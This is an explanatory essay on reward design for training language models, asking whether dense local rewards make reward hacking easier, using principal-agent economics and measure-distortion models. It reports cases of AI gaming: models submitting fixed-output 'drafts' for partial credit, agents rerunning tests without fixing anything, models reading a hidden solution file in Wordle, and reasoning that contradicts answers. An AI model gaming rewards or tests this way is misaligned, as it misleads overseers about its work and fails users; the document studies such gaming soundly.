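# Does splitting a reward into many local signals widen or narrow the room for gaming?

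## Outcome rewards, local rewards and what counts as gaming

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behavior, then adjusting the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers can give one *outcome reward* for the final result, such as a point for a correct answer. Researchers call this reward sparse because it comes rarely. Developers can also give many smaller *local rewards* for single steps, criteria or test cases, which together make a dense reward. A system can *game* either kind by raising its reward without doing the work that the reward stands for.

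Two overviews from 2026 disagree on whether outcome rewards or local rewards are easier to game. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, hold that sparse rewards are harder to game because "they offer fewer degrees of freedom". They argue that each term added to a reward gives the model something else to exploit. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, includes a table comparing reward models that score only final answers with process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a written chain of reasoning. Roitman marks the final-answer models "easier to hack" and the step-scoring models "harder to hack". Roitman gives no reason in the table, but nearby appeals to potential-based shaping, a way of adding step rewards that leaves the best policy unchanged. Taken alone, that guarantee would only keep step rewards from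 making matters worse, because any loophole already in the outcome reward would remain.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a fuller argument for many signals in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. A single score combines many qualities into one number, so very different behaviors, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can earn the same reward. Training then drifts toward whichever is easier to produce. Finer signals break some of these ties. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*. They rate outcome scoring the most resistant to gaming because it relies on checks against known answers, and they expect step scores to invite padding. They support this with figures from PRM800K, a collection of math solutions that people graded step by step. The standard deviation of length is 71.7 tokens (the word fragments in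 which models read and write) for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions. This is weak evidence because it shows that step lengths vary a lot, but not that a model exploits the variation.

Some of this dispute is about graders, the programs or models that decide whether a step, criterion or test is satisfied. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a way to combine step scores with outcome checks, calls outcome rewards hard to hack provided the grader is trustworthy, and warns that learned step graders can be biased or badly calibrated. Comparing an exact answer-checker with a learned step grader therefore changes both the number of signals and their quality.

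### Why anyone uses local rewards

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$ over $T$ steps. Under an outcome reward, every term except $r_T$ is zero.

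This leaves training with the problem of credit assignment, which the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) treats as the central bottleneck. If a model writes two thousand tokens and the program fails, the reward doesn't indicate which tokens caused the failure. According to *VICT* (2026), training methods often give every action in an attempt the same credit, so they discourage the correct lines of a failed program as much as the bug.

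Learning from outcome rewards is harder when success is rare. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from how far each attempt's reward is above or below the group average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, eight independent attempts will all fail about 82 percent of the time.

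*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a video-generating model on puzzles with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. On mazes, which the model could often solve already, success rose from 66.1 to 72.9 percent over 1,000 training steps. On a harder puzzle, FlowFree, it rose from 2.4 to 2.5 percent. Partial credit for intermediate properties of a solution gives a model that rarely succeeds something to learn from before its first success.

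*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) formally defines reward density as the share of possible moves between situations that give a reward above the baseline, which is usually zero. A reward is sparse when that share is far below one, with no fixed cutoff. The paper also argues that sparsity alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is. The two puzzles support this, since the same all-or-nothing rule worked on one and failed on the other.

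### Three ways to divide a reward

Suppose a model must write a program that sorts customer records by date, and ten hidden tests check the program. An outcome reward is 1 if the program passes all ten and 0 otherwise. DeepCoder's developers chose a rule of this sort for their program-writing model. According to VentureBeat's *deepcoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14b open model*, they wanted to stop the model from learning tricks such as printing memorized answers to public tests.

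*Partial credit* rewards degrees of success, so a program that passes seven of the ten tests scores 0.7. It can also reward progress short of passing a test. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program some reward for valid syntax, more for running and more again for producing output. It does this because a program that reads its input and computes a value but never prints it scores zero on a strict test, even though the fix is small.

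*Step scores* divide the work into successive steps. Before writing any code, the model might reason that some records lack a date, that these should go last, and that the rest need sorting. A grader scores each of these steps as it comes. For an agent, a model that acts through tools, the steps are actions such as opening a file or running a test.

A *rubric* splits the reward among different qualities of the work. A grader marks each criterion on a weighted list as met or unmet, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met. For the sorting program, the rubric might give 0.5 for handling empty input, 0.3 for readable names and 0.2 for comments. Wang and colleagues associate rubrics with open-ended work, which has no answer key and for which a single overall score is too coarse.

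The three differ in how much they measure that the original reward did not. Passing seven tests is the same kind of evidence as passing ten, only in smaller units. The rubric adds readability, which the tests don't measure, and a new grader who can misjudge it. A step score rates the steps taken to write the program and may arrive before anyone knows whether the program works. An argument about "dense rewards" that holds for one of these can easily fail for another.

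Denser feedback does not always need new measurements. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) spreads the single final reward over the parts of a response using Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among contributors. The shares add up to the final reward, so the model gets earlier and finer feedback without any change in the total reward for a finished response.

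### Replacing the outcome reward or adding to it

Designers can also use local rewards in two ways. They can drop the outcome reward and train on the local ones alone, or keep it and add the local ones with some weight $\lambda$:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \sum_t r_t$$

Zheng and colleagues describe two ways of using step scores. Early work on math reasoning trained on step scores instead of the correctness signal. A later method uses both the step scores and the correctness signal, and discards responses on which they conflict.

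If step scores replace the outcome reward, a working sorting program earns nothing for working, except to the extent that the step scores track whether it works. If step scores are added to the outcome reward, failure always lowers the total reward, by an amount that depends on the outcome reward's weight. Suppose the model can write ten reasoning steps, each earning up to 0.2, and a working program earns 1. Good-looking reasoning can then earn 2, twice the reward for a working program, so keeping the outcome reward does not by itself prevent gaming.

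Local rewards can also be penalties. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a coding agent that earns reward for following a sensible workflow, including repeated attempts to fix a fault and retry. The agent can satisfy a lenient grader by running the same test command several times and fixing nothing. The remedy was to add another local signal that gives each tool call either −1 or 0. Because this signal is never positive, the agent cannot accumulate reward from it by repeating calls.

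### What counts as gaming

Gaming, also called reward hacking or specification gaming, is raising the measured reward without raising the value it stands for. The underlying principle is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues write the true objective as $r^\star$ and the reward in use as $\tilde{r}$, and use "hacking" for cases where training shifts a model toward outputs that score high on $\tilde{r}$ while $r^\star$ gets worse. This is slightly narrower than the definition above, which also covers cases where the measured reward rises and the value stays the same.

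Whether a model has gamed a reward depends on what the designers wanted. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports that an outcome-only reward for chess problems improved accuracy but sharply degraded the written reasoning. Nearly 70 percent of one model's predictions contradicted its own analysis of who was winning. This was severe gaming if the designers also wanted an explanation that a player could rely on, but it wasn't gaming if they wanted only correct answers.

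Whether an outcome reward is enough depends on the field. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats the final answer as an adequate signal in mathematics but not in medicine, where a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning can still harm a patient. In software, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that tests check only the final state of the code, so an agent can pass them by a shortcut that no one debugging honestly would take.

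I suspect much of the disagreement between the overviews starts here.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse reward can leave a model right for the wrong reasons, but they list this as a drawback of coarse feedback, separate from hacking. Wang and colleagues count it as hacking, so the two groups would count different numbers of hacking cases given the same facts.

### Room for gaming and ease of gaming

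A reward can be "harder to game" in two senses. It can leave less *room for gaming*, which is the best value any policy could achieve minus the value of the policy that earns the most reward. It can also make any way of gaming it harder to find during training.

A 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues, restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), limits when an imperfect reward can be safe. A pair of rewards is unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. When the set of available policies is rich enough (roughly, when a policy's probabilities can shift slightly in any direction), a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. A second theorem shows that useful unhackable substitutes do exist for a finite set of policies, under a mild condition. Neither result favors sparse or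 dense rewards. Hackability in this sense also doesn't determine how much room there is for gaming, because the change that raises one reward and lowers the other may be between two mediocre policies and not involve the best one.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied how easy it was to cheat while keeping the reward for cheating fixed. Five models played the word game Wordle with a file containing the solution hidden on the computer. There were six levels of concealment, from lying in the open to encrypted and buried in a dense tree of folders, with 30 runs per model at each level. The average hack rate fell at every step up in difficulty. Two of the models cheated in every run when the file lay in the open and never at any other level. The models had already been trained, so the experiment measures how readily a model takes a shortcut, which is only a proxy for how readily a model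 would discover one during training.

A change that only delays gaming can also appear to prevent it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports training runs in which step scores were the only reward. Gaming appeared with both step graders tested, but substantially later with one.

Partial credit can make gaming easier without adding room for it. *Agnostics* (2025) trained a small model to write programs in Lua. The reward was 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that ran without error but gave a wrong answer. On any problem the model can solve, solving it still earns the most reward, so the 0.2 adds no room for gaming. Yet the model often went for the 0.2 by submitting what it called a "draft", a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". It solved fewer problems than a model from the same project trained without the partial credit.

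An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and, when it fails, still runs cleanly 70 percent of the time. Its expected reward is $p + 0.2 \times 0.7 \times (1-p)$, or $0.14 + 0.86p$. Printing "0" gets a near-certain 0.2. An honest attempt has a higher expected reward only once $p$ exceeds about 7 percent, and a model that starts below that threshold learns to stop making the attempts that could raise $p$ above it.

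A change of reward can even shrink the room for gaming while making gaming easier, or do the reverse. In the sorting example, the designers might add to the ten tests a criterion that every function must carry a comment. If users value comments, the top-scoring program is now likely to be a better one, so the room for gaming shrinks. But gaming becomes easier, because a model can paste the same empty comment above every function on the first day of training, long before it can pass ten tests. Now suppose the designers drop the comment criterion, and the all-or-nothing test suite has one obscure flaw that lets a program switch the tests off. The room for gaming is then enormous, since full reward requires no working program, but a weak model may train for a long time without finding the flaw.

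## How one imperfect measure distorts effort

Economists studied gaming in pay schemes long before anyone trained language models on rewards. In their models, a *principal*, such as an employer, sets the pay, and an *agent*, such as a worker, responds to it. The principal cannot see how the agent spends the day, so pay depends on a *performance measure*, an observable quantity such as units sold.

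Early models gave the agent only one kind of effort, so the principal only had to decide how strongly to reward it. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, so pay also affected how the agent divided attention among them. Their leading example was a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the basic skills on the tests. The opponents thought a fixed wage would be better than a bonus based only on test scores. A model with one task can't capture their objection, because it has no second task for the agent to neglect.

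### The model with several tasks

The agent chooses an amount of effort for each of $n$ tasks, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. This effort is worth $V(a)$ to the principal and costs the agent $C(a)$. In the simplest version, the principal sees one noisy signal per task, $x_i = a_i + \varepsilon_i$. The errors $\varepsilon_i$ average zero. Their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each error, $\sigma_i^2$, and records how the errors move together. Pay is linear in the signals:

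$$w = s + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

Here $s$ is a salary and $b_i$ is the bonus per unit of signal $i$.

The agent dislikes risk, and $r$ measures how much. With normally distributed errors and an exponential utility function, the agent's cost of bearing uncertain pay is $\tfrac12 r\,b^\top\Sigma b$, where $b^\top\Sigma b$ is the variance of the pay. The principal is indifferent to risk. Pay is only a transfer between the two, so its average amount cancels when their gains are added together. The best contract therefore maximizes the surplus

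$$V(a) - C(a) - \tfrac12 r\,b^\top\Sigma b$$

The principal chooses $b$ but not $a$. The agent adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays, so $b_i = C_i$, the marginal cost of effort on task $i$. Putting $C_i$ in place of $b_i$ in the surplus and maximizing gives the best bonuses:

$$b = (I + r\,[C_{ij}]\,\Sigma)^{-1}\,V'$$

$V'$ lists the marginal values of the tasks, $V_i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $C_{ij}$ is the amount by which extra effort on task $j$ raises the marginal cost of effort on task $i$. If the tasks don't affect each other's costs and the errors are independent, the formula reduces to

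$$b_i = \frac{V_i}{1 + r\,C_{ii}\,\sigma_i^2}$$

Each bonus then depends only on its own task. If the signal is exact, the bonus equals the task's full marginal value. The bonus shrinks as the signal gets noisier, because tying pay to a noisier signal exposes the agent to more risk.

Pay in the model is linear, so any distortion comes from what the signals capture, not from the shape of the pay scheme. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a salesperson who earns a single bonus for reaching a monthly target. Once she has reached the target, or has fallen too far behind to reach it, she gains by pushing sales into the next month. Under a straight commission, every sale pays the same however much she has already sold, so she gains nothing by waiting.

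### How a noisy signal for one task weakens pay on another

The tasks usually compete. An hour spent drilling for the test leaves the teacher with less time or energy for teaching students to think, so $C_{12}$ is positive and the bonuses depend on each other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both tasks have a marginal value of 1, that $r$, $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are all 1, and that $C_{12}$ is 0.5. Test scores measure basic skills exactly. If the signal for thinking skills is also exact, both bonuses should be 1. If its error has a variance of 1, the best bonus for thinking skills falls to 0.5, and the best bonus for test scores falls to 0.75 even though the test is as accurate as before. As the variance grows without limit, the best bonus for test scores falls toward 0.5.

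A principal can encourage a task by paying for it, or by paying less for whatever competes with it, so that the agent gives up less by turning to it. As the task's signal gets noisier, paying for it gets more expensive, and the principal has to rely more on lowering the pay for competing tasks.

With no signal at all for thinking skills, only the second way is left. Holmström and Milgrom derive the best bonus for test scores in that case:

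$$b_1 = \frac{V_1 - V_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

The numerator is the value of a little more basic-skills teaching minus the value of the thinking-skills teaching it displaces. The formula applies only if the teacher does some of both, so it assumes teachers will teach some thinking skills without being paid extra for it. As a numerical example, suppose test scores are exact and the cost function is $C = \tfrac12a_1^2 + \tfrac12a_2^2 + \tfrac12a_1a_2 - a_1 - a_2$, where the last two terms represent the satisfaction of teaching.

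| Bonus for test scores | Effort on basic skills | Effort on thinking skills | Surplus if thinking skills are worth 1 per unit | Surplus if they are worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

When the two kinds of teaching are equally valuable, a moderate bonus helps a little, and a bonus equal to the full value of basic skills is no better than none. When thinking skills are worth twice as much, the best bonus is zero, even though the test measures basic skills perfectly. If they are worth more than that, the bonus in the formula becomes negative, which penalizes good test scores. A teacher could presumably avoid this penalty by lowering the scores without any effort, in which case the best bonus is still zero.

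This result depends on the sign of $C_{12}$. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking skills, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best bonus for test scores is higher than it would be for basic skills alone. The opponents of test-based pay were therefore right only if the two kinds of teaching compete for teachers' effort.

### When all effort comes from one pool

Competition between tasks is strongest when the agent cares only about total effort and not about how it is divided, so the cost is $C(a_1 + a_2)$.

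The worker then puts all their time into whichever task pays more, however small the difference. Suppose a worker has 40 hours a week, and one task pays \$10.00 an hour and the other \$10.10. Each hour moved to the second task earns ten cents more and takes no extra effort, so the worker spends all 40 hours on it. The worker gains \$4 a week, and the principal gets none of the first task done.

With the teacher's cost function, the gap in effort between the two tasks equals the gap in pay divided by $1 - C_{12}$. When $C_{12}$ is 0.5, a pay gap of 0.01 produces an effort gap of only 0.02, but when $C_{12}$ is 0.99, it produces an effort gap of 1. As $C_{12}$ approaches 1, the tasks become perfect substitutes and even the smallest pay gap sends all the effort to the better-paid task.

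To get such an agent to work on both tasks, the principal has to pay exactly the same for each. The agent is then indifferent between them and willing to divide the time as the principal asks. But if one task has no signal, its bonus can only be zero, so the other task's bonus has to be zero too.

A homeowner hiring a contractor for a renovation can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless to the homeowner. Holmström and Milgrom prove that a flat fee is best in a case like this. The contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work for a flat fee, because some work is pleasant or at least not unpleasant, and the homeowner can ask for that work to be divided sensibly between speed and care. If the homeowner adds any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor puts all the effort into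 speed and the job is worth nothing. A penalty for punctuality also fails, because the contractor neglects the schedule and works less in total.

The result depends heavily on the contractor's willingness to do some work without a bonus. A contractor who worked only when paid by results would do nothing for a flat fee, so the fixed wage would have no advantage. Even if the contractor is willing to work without a bonus, the homeowner gets only as much effort as the contractor is happy to give.

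### When the measure itself is distorted

Besides missing useful effort, a signal can respond to the wrong things. Holmström and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who tried to raise her own rating by giving her students the answers to a statewide test. The test scores rewarded an activity with no value, not just a shift from one worthwhile kind of teaching to another.

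George Baker analyzed measures of this kind in papers from 1992 and 2002. In the 1992 model, the agent has private information. For instance, a salesperson may know which customers are worth visiting today, while the measure counts every visit equally. Treating effort in each circumstance as a separate task turns this into a model with many tasks and one measure, the form Gibbons (2001) sets out in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*.

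True value is $f \cdot a = f_1a_1 + f_2a_2$, where $f$ gives the true value of each unit of effort. The measure is $g \cdot a = g_1a_1 + g_2a_2$, where $g$ gives how much each unit of effort changes the measure. Both may include noise, which makes no difference as long as the agent is risk-neutral. The agent's disutility from effort is $\tfrac12|a|^2$, or $\tfrac12(a_1^2 + a_2^2)$. No court could verify true value, so no contract can depend on it, and pay is instead a salary plus $b$ times the measure.

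The best contract follows in four steps.

1. The agent maximizes $b\,(g \cdot a) - \tfrac12|a|^2$ and chooses $a = b\,g$. Effort goes to the tasks in the proportions in which they move the measure.
2. The surplus is true value minus effort cost, $b\,(f \cdot g) - \tfrac12 b^2|g|^2$.
3. This is largest at $b^* = (f \cdot g)/|g|^2$, which gives a surplus of $(f \cdot g)^2/(2|g|^2)$.
4. If the principal could dictate effort, the best choice would be $a = f$, with a surplus of $\tfrac12|f|^2$. Dividing the surplus in step 3 by this ideal gives

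$$\frac{(f \cdot g)^2}{|f|^2\,|g|^2} = \cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$.

Geometrically, the principal wants the agent to go to the point $f$ but can only send the agent along the line through $g$. The bonus sets how far along that line the agent goes. The best bonus takes the agent to the point on the line nearest to $f$, and the surplus lost is half the squared distance between that point and $f$.

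If $f = (1,1)$ and $g = (1,0)$, both tasks are equally valuable, but the measure registers only the first. The angle $\theta$ is 45 degrees, so $\cos^2\theta$ is one half. The best bonus is 1, and the agent puts 1 unit of effort into the first task and none into the second. This gives a value of 1, a cost of one half and a surplus of one half. In the ideal case, the agent puts 1 unit into each task, which gives a value of 2, a cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. The measure loses half the ideal surplus, entirely because the agent neglects the second task.

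Swapping the two vectors gives manipulation instead of neglect. Now only the first task has value, $f = (1,0)$, but both tasks raise the measure equally, $g = (1,1)$. The angle between the vectors is the same, so the best contract again loses half the ideal surplus, but the best bonus is now only one half. A bonus of 1 would make the agent put 1 unit into each task, producing a value of 1 at a cost of 1, so the surplus would be zero, and any larger bonus would make it negative.

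Holmström interprets the Wells Fargo scandal this way. The bank's branch managers earned bonuses for selling customers additional products. As targets tightened, some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. Opening these accounts was the second, worthless task, and it raised measured sales just as real selling did. The accounts brought in about \$2.6 million, and the bank paid \$185 million in penalties.

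The best bonus can also be written as $(|f|/|g|)\cos\theta$, which separates a measure's scale from its direction. A measure with the wrong scale, such as one that counts cents where dollars matter, does no harm because the principal can shrink the bonus to match. No choice of $b$ can repair a measure that points in the wrong direction. Economists call this mismatch *distortion* and its absence *congruity*. The loss it causes resembles the room for gaming, but effort is costly here, so the principal can limit how hard the agent optimizes by offering a weaker bonus. This doesn't settle whether adding a second distorted measure would bring the agent closer to $f$.

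Baker also used the model to show that a measure can correlate closely with true value and still be a poor basis for rewards. Gibbons points out that a division's earnings and the firm's share price can rise and fall together because the business cycle moves both, yet paying managers on earnings leads them to ignore the long run. In the extreme case, true value depends only on the first task and the measure only on the second, apart from one large random shock that affects both. The correlation is then nearly perfect, but a bonus based on the measure produces nothing of value.

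Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the formula $\cos^2\theta$ holds only when the tasks are equally costly and don't affect each other's costs. He works through a version of the manipulation example in which effort on either task makes the other easier. The best contract then achieves three quarters of the ideal surplus, because an agent with those costs would have done some of the second task anyway. Unequal costs can instead lower the share, because neglecting a task loses more surplus when the task is less costly. If $f$ is $(1,1)$, $g$ is $(1,0)$ and the unmeasured task costs a third as much as the measured one, Budde's general formula gives a share of only one quarter. The loss depends on the gap between the effort the agent chooses and the effort the principal would choose, and the angle between $f$ and $g$ is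 only a convenient proxy for that gap.

### What risk aversion adds

Holmström and Milgrom assume a risk-averse agent in their main model, while the derivation of $\cos^2\theta$ assumes a risk-neutral one. Making the agent risk-neutral removes only the part of the first kind of distortion that comes from noise. If every task has a signal that is right on average, setting risk aversion $r$ to zero in the formula for the best bonuses gives $b = V'$, which is full pay for every task. The contract then achieves the ideal surplus however noisy the signals are.

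A task with no signal is different, because the distortion comes from what the bonus leaves out. The proof about the home contractor therefore holds even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk, and the same is true of Baker's model. The standard remedy for an agent who is indifferent to risk is to sell the job: the agent pays a fixed fee, keeps everything the work is worth, and so has every reason to do it well. This requires someone to observe what the work is worth. If only $g \cdot a$ is observable, the agent can buy only the right to $g \cdot a$ and will work to increase that.

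Risk aversion then comes on top of distortion. Budde shows that, with independent and equally costly tasks, the share of the ideal surplus that the best contract achieves is a product:

$$\cos^2\theta \times \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2/|g|^2}$$

In the example with $f = (1,1)$ and $g = (1,0)$, setting both $r$ and the error variance $\sigma^2$ to 1 halves the surplus a second time, leaving a quarter. More precise measurement can reverse the second halving but not the first.

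The risk part of the theory also has weaker support. It predicts less incentive pay in more uncertain environments, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that empirical research has had little success in finding this. That is a reason for caution about the $r\sigma^2$ terms in the formulas, but not about the losses that remain when $r$ is zero.

### Weaker pay and its alternatives

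In both models, the first remedy is to weaken the incentive. This helps explain why so many employees earn fixed wages even where employers have good data on part of their work. Holmström and Milgrom point to fast-food chains. Franchisees of firms such as McDonald's and Burger King paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while the managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who runs down the store to raise this year's sales bears the loss in its value. Because a salaried manager doesn't bear that loss, a strong sales bonus could lead the manager to run down the store. The comparison fits the theory but doesn't test it, since people who buy a franchise may differ from people who take a salaried job.

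Weaker incentive pay also reduces the agent's effort on the measured task. A principal with several agents can avoid some of this loss by dividing the work according to how measurable it is. Some agents take the tasks with good signals and get strong incentives, while others take the rest and get weak ones. No one then has a reason to neglect hard-to-measure work for easy-to-measure work. Holmström suggests this for schools, where some teachers could specialize in social and other skills that tests miss and not be held accountable for test results. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and a contractor can't make one person responsible for punctuality and another for care.

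Another remedy is to choose a different agent rather than change the contract. In the teacher example, the outcome depended on how much the teacher would do for thinking skills without a bonus. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, argues that firms do best to hire managers who personally favor whatever the firm measures badly. The firm can then pay strongly for what it measures well and rely on the manager's preferences to prevent neglect of the rest. This could explain why some companies that profess social goals hire chief executives who care about those goals but tie little of their pay to meeting them. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, contrast this with the conventional advice to appoint managers who share the investors' preferences. When some goals are measured better than others, a manager with exactly the investors' preferences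 may be worse for them than one who cares more than they do about the poorly measured goal.

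## When adding more measures reduces distortion and when it adds to it

A principal with one distorted measure can weaken the bonus or look for a different agent, but a more obvious response is to add another measure. A school worried about teachers drilling for the test could add classroom inspections, and a bank could track complaints alongside sales. Each added measure is another way to steer the agent's effort, but also another number the agent can game.

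### What several measures can reach

Keep the risk-neutral agent whose effort costs $\tfrac12|a|^2$, but let the principal pay on $m$ exact measures, $g_1, \dots, g_m$, with a separate bonus for each. The agent then chooses

$$a = b_1g_1 + b_2g_2 + \dots + b_mg_m$$

With one measure, the principal could send the agent only along a line. Two measures that point in different directions open up a plane, and each further independent measure adds a dimension. Completing the square in the surplus shows what the principal should do with this freedom:

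$$f \cdot a - \tfrac12|a|^2 = \tfrac12|f|^2 - \tfrac12|f - a|^2$$

The first term on the right is the ideal surplus and the second is the loss. The best contract therefore sends the agent to whichever reachable point lies nearest to $f$. Mathematicians call this point the projection of $f$ onto the span of the measures. If $G$ is the matrix with the measures as its columns, and no measure is a combination of the others, the bonuses that reach it are

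$$b^* = (G^\top G)^{-1}G^\top f$$

Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, takes this formula from Feltham and Xie's 1994 paper on how several imperfect measures combine. He also shows that the share of the ideal surplus is the squared cosine of the angle between $f$ and its projection, so the $\cos^2\theta$ result for one measure is a special case.

Another measure therefore never hurts a principal who chooses the bonuses well, because the principal can keep the old contract by setting the new measure's bonus to zero. And if there are as many independent measures as tasks, the principal can match $f$ exactly, even if every measure is distorted. In the bank example, the number of accounts opened rises equally with real selling and with fake accounts, so it is $(1,1)$, while true value is $(1,0)$. The number of unused accounts is $(0,1)$. Paying 1 for each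 account opened and deducting 1 for each unused account rewards only real selling.

### An example with three actions

Suppose an agent solves technical problems for a client and can put effort into three actions: solving the problem, checking the answer, and making the work look careful without improving it (display). Solving and checking are equally valuable and display is worthless, so $f = (1,1,0)$. The ideal contract would produce 1 unit each of solving and checking, for a surplus of 1.

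The outcome measure is $(1,\,0.5,\,0)$. It gives full credit for solving but half credit for checking, perhaps because many errors surface long after the client has accepted the work. If the contract uses this measure alone, the best bonus is 1.2. The agent then does 1.2 units of solving, 0.6 of checking and no display, and the contract achieves 90 percent of the ideal surplus.

The principal now adds a local measure, a score for how thoroughly the agent appears to have checked. Its weights on solving, checking and display are $(0,1,2)$, so a unit of display raises the score twice as much as a unit of real checking. Alone, this measure would achieve only 10 percent of the ideal surplus, but it helps here because the agent was checking too little and the score responds to checking. The formula gives a bonus of about 1.17 for the outcome measure and 0.08 for the local one. The agent then does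 1.17 units of solving, 0.67 of checking and 0.17 of display, and the share of the ideal surplus achieved rises to 91.7 percent.

To see why a small bonus helps, hold the outcome bonus at 1.2 and let $w$ be the bonus for the local measure. The surplus is

$$0.9 + 0.4w - 2.5w^2$$

The benefit of extra checking grows in proportion to $w$, while the main loss, from effort spent on display, grows with $w^2$. That loss is therefore tiny when the bonus is small. The net gain peaks at $w = 0.08$ and is gone by $w = 0.16$, so only a narrow range of bonuses helps.

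### The value of a noisy signal

The best-known argument for more measures concerns noise, which the example has so far left out. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when a principal who already pays on an outcome $x$ can gain by also paying on a second signal $y$. His answer, the *informativeness principle*, is that $y$ has value if and only if it carries information about the agent's effort beyond what $x$ carries. Formally, $y$ is useless when the joint probability of the two signals, given effort $a$, splits into two factors:

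$$p(x, y \mid a) = q(x,y)\,h(x,a)$$

Effort appears only in the factor without $y$, so anyone who knows $x$ learns nothing more about effort from $y$.

In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running, but the machine can also break down because of a component he doesn't look after. If an inspector can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control. In accident insurance, if a customer's care affects the chance of an accident but not the size of the damage, the size has no value as a signal, because the fact that an accident happened already gives all the relevant information. A risk-neutral insurer should then charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest, however large the bill.

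Holmstrom proves that an informative signal is worth using however noisy it is, provided it costs nothing to obtain and use. The principal can attach so little pay to the signal that the added risk is negligible beside the improvement in incentives. In the three-action example, the local measure also remains useful when it is noisy and the agent is risk-averse. If the agent has a risk aversion of 1 and the local measure has an error variance of 5, the best local bonus halves, from 0.08 to 0.04, and the gain over using the outcome measure alone shrinks from 1.7 percentage points to 0.8.

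Noise in the outcome measure, by contrast, shifts weight toward the local measure. Suppose the local measure is exact again and the outcome measure has an error variance of 1. The best outcome bonus falls from 1.17 to 0.64, while the best local bonus rises from 0.08 to 0.14. The principal now accepts more display, 0.27 units instead of 0.17, to expose the agent to less risk. *Balancing Performance Measures* (Datar, Kulp and Lambert, 2001) analyzes this trade-off between congruity and risk. It shows that making a measure more sensitive to the agent's actions doesn't necessarily increase its best weight, even if the measure is perfectly congruent with the firm's outcome. With a single kind of effort, greater sensitivity would increase that weight.

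Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, shows that noise can also make it undesirable to eliminate distortion entirely. With at least as many independent measures as tasks, the principal can still induce effort in the ideal proportions. But this is best only if the measures' errors vary together in a pattern that matches how the measures respond to effort. Otherwise, the principal does better to accept some distortion in exchange for less risk.

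*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) describes the informativeness principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in its field, and extends it to agents who may be tempted to do something very different, not just to make slightly less effort. But Holmstrom warned that an informative signal may have no value if the principal can use only a limited class of contracts, such as linear ones. His theorem also doesn't show how much a signal is worth, which matters when collecting it takes money or effort.

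A more serious limitation is that the original model has only one kind of effort. Comparing an agent with colleagues is informative because they face the same market conditions, so the comparison filters out luck. But Holmström points out in his Nobel lecture that it can also discourage colleagues from cooperating or encourage them to collude. He also gives the example of oil executives, whose pay rises and falls with the oil price. Removing the whole effect of the price from their pay would make it a more accurate indicator of effort, but would distort their investment decisions, which should depend on the price.

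### Balanced scorecards

In the 1990s, Robert Kaplan and David Norton popularized the *balanced scorecard*, a set of financial and nonfinancial measures that a firm derives from its strategy. They were wary of turning it into a pay formula because, under a weighted sum, a manager could earn a large bonus by excelling on a few goals and neglecting the rest. They suggested paying bonuses only when the manager reached a minimum level on every critical measure.

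Budde asks whether the worry is justified when the measures are weighted optimally. He calls a set of measures balanced if the agent cannot move any one of them without also moving another measure or true value, and minimal if no measure is a combination of the others. He proves that, with a risk-neutral agent, a linear contract on a balanced set achieves the ideal surplus, and that every measure in the set is needed if it is also minimal. The first result seems to require minimality too. Two copies of the same distorted measure count as balanced, because the agent cannot move one without the other, but a contract on both achieves no more than a contract on one.

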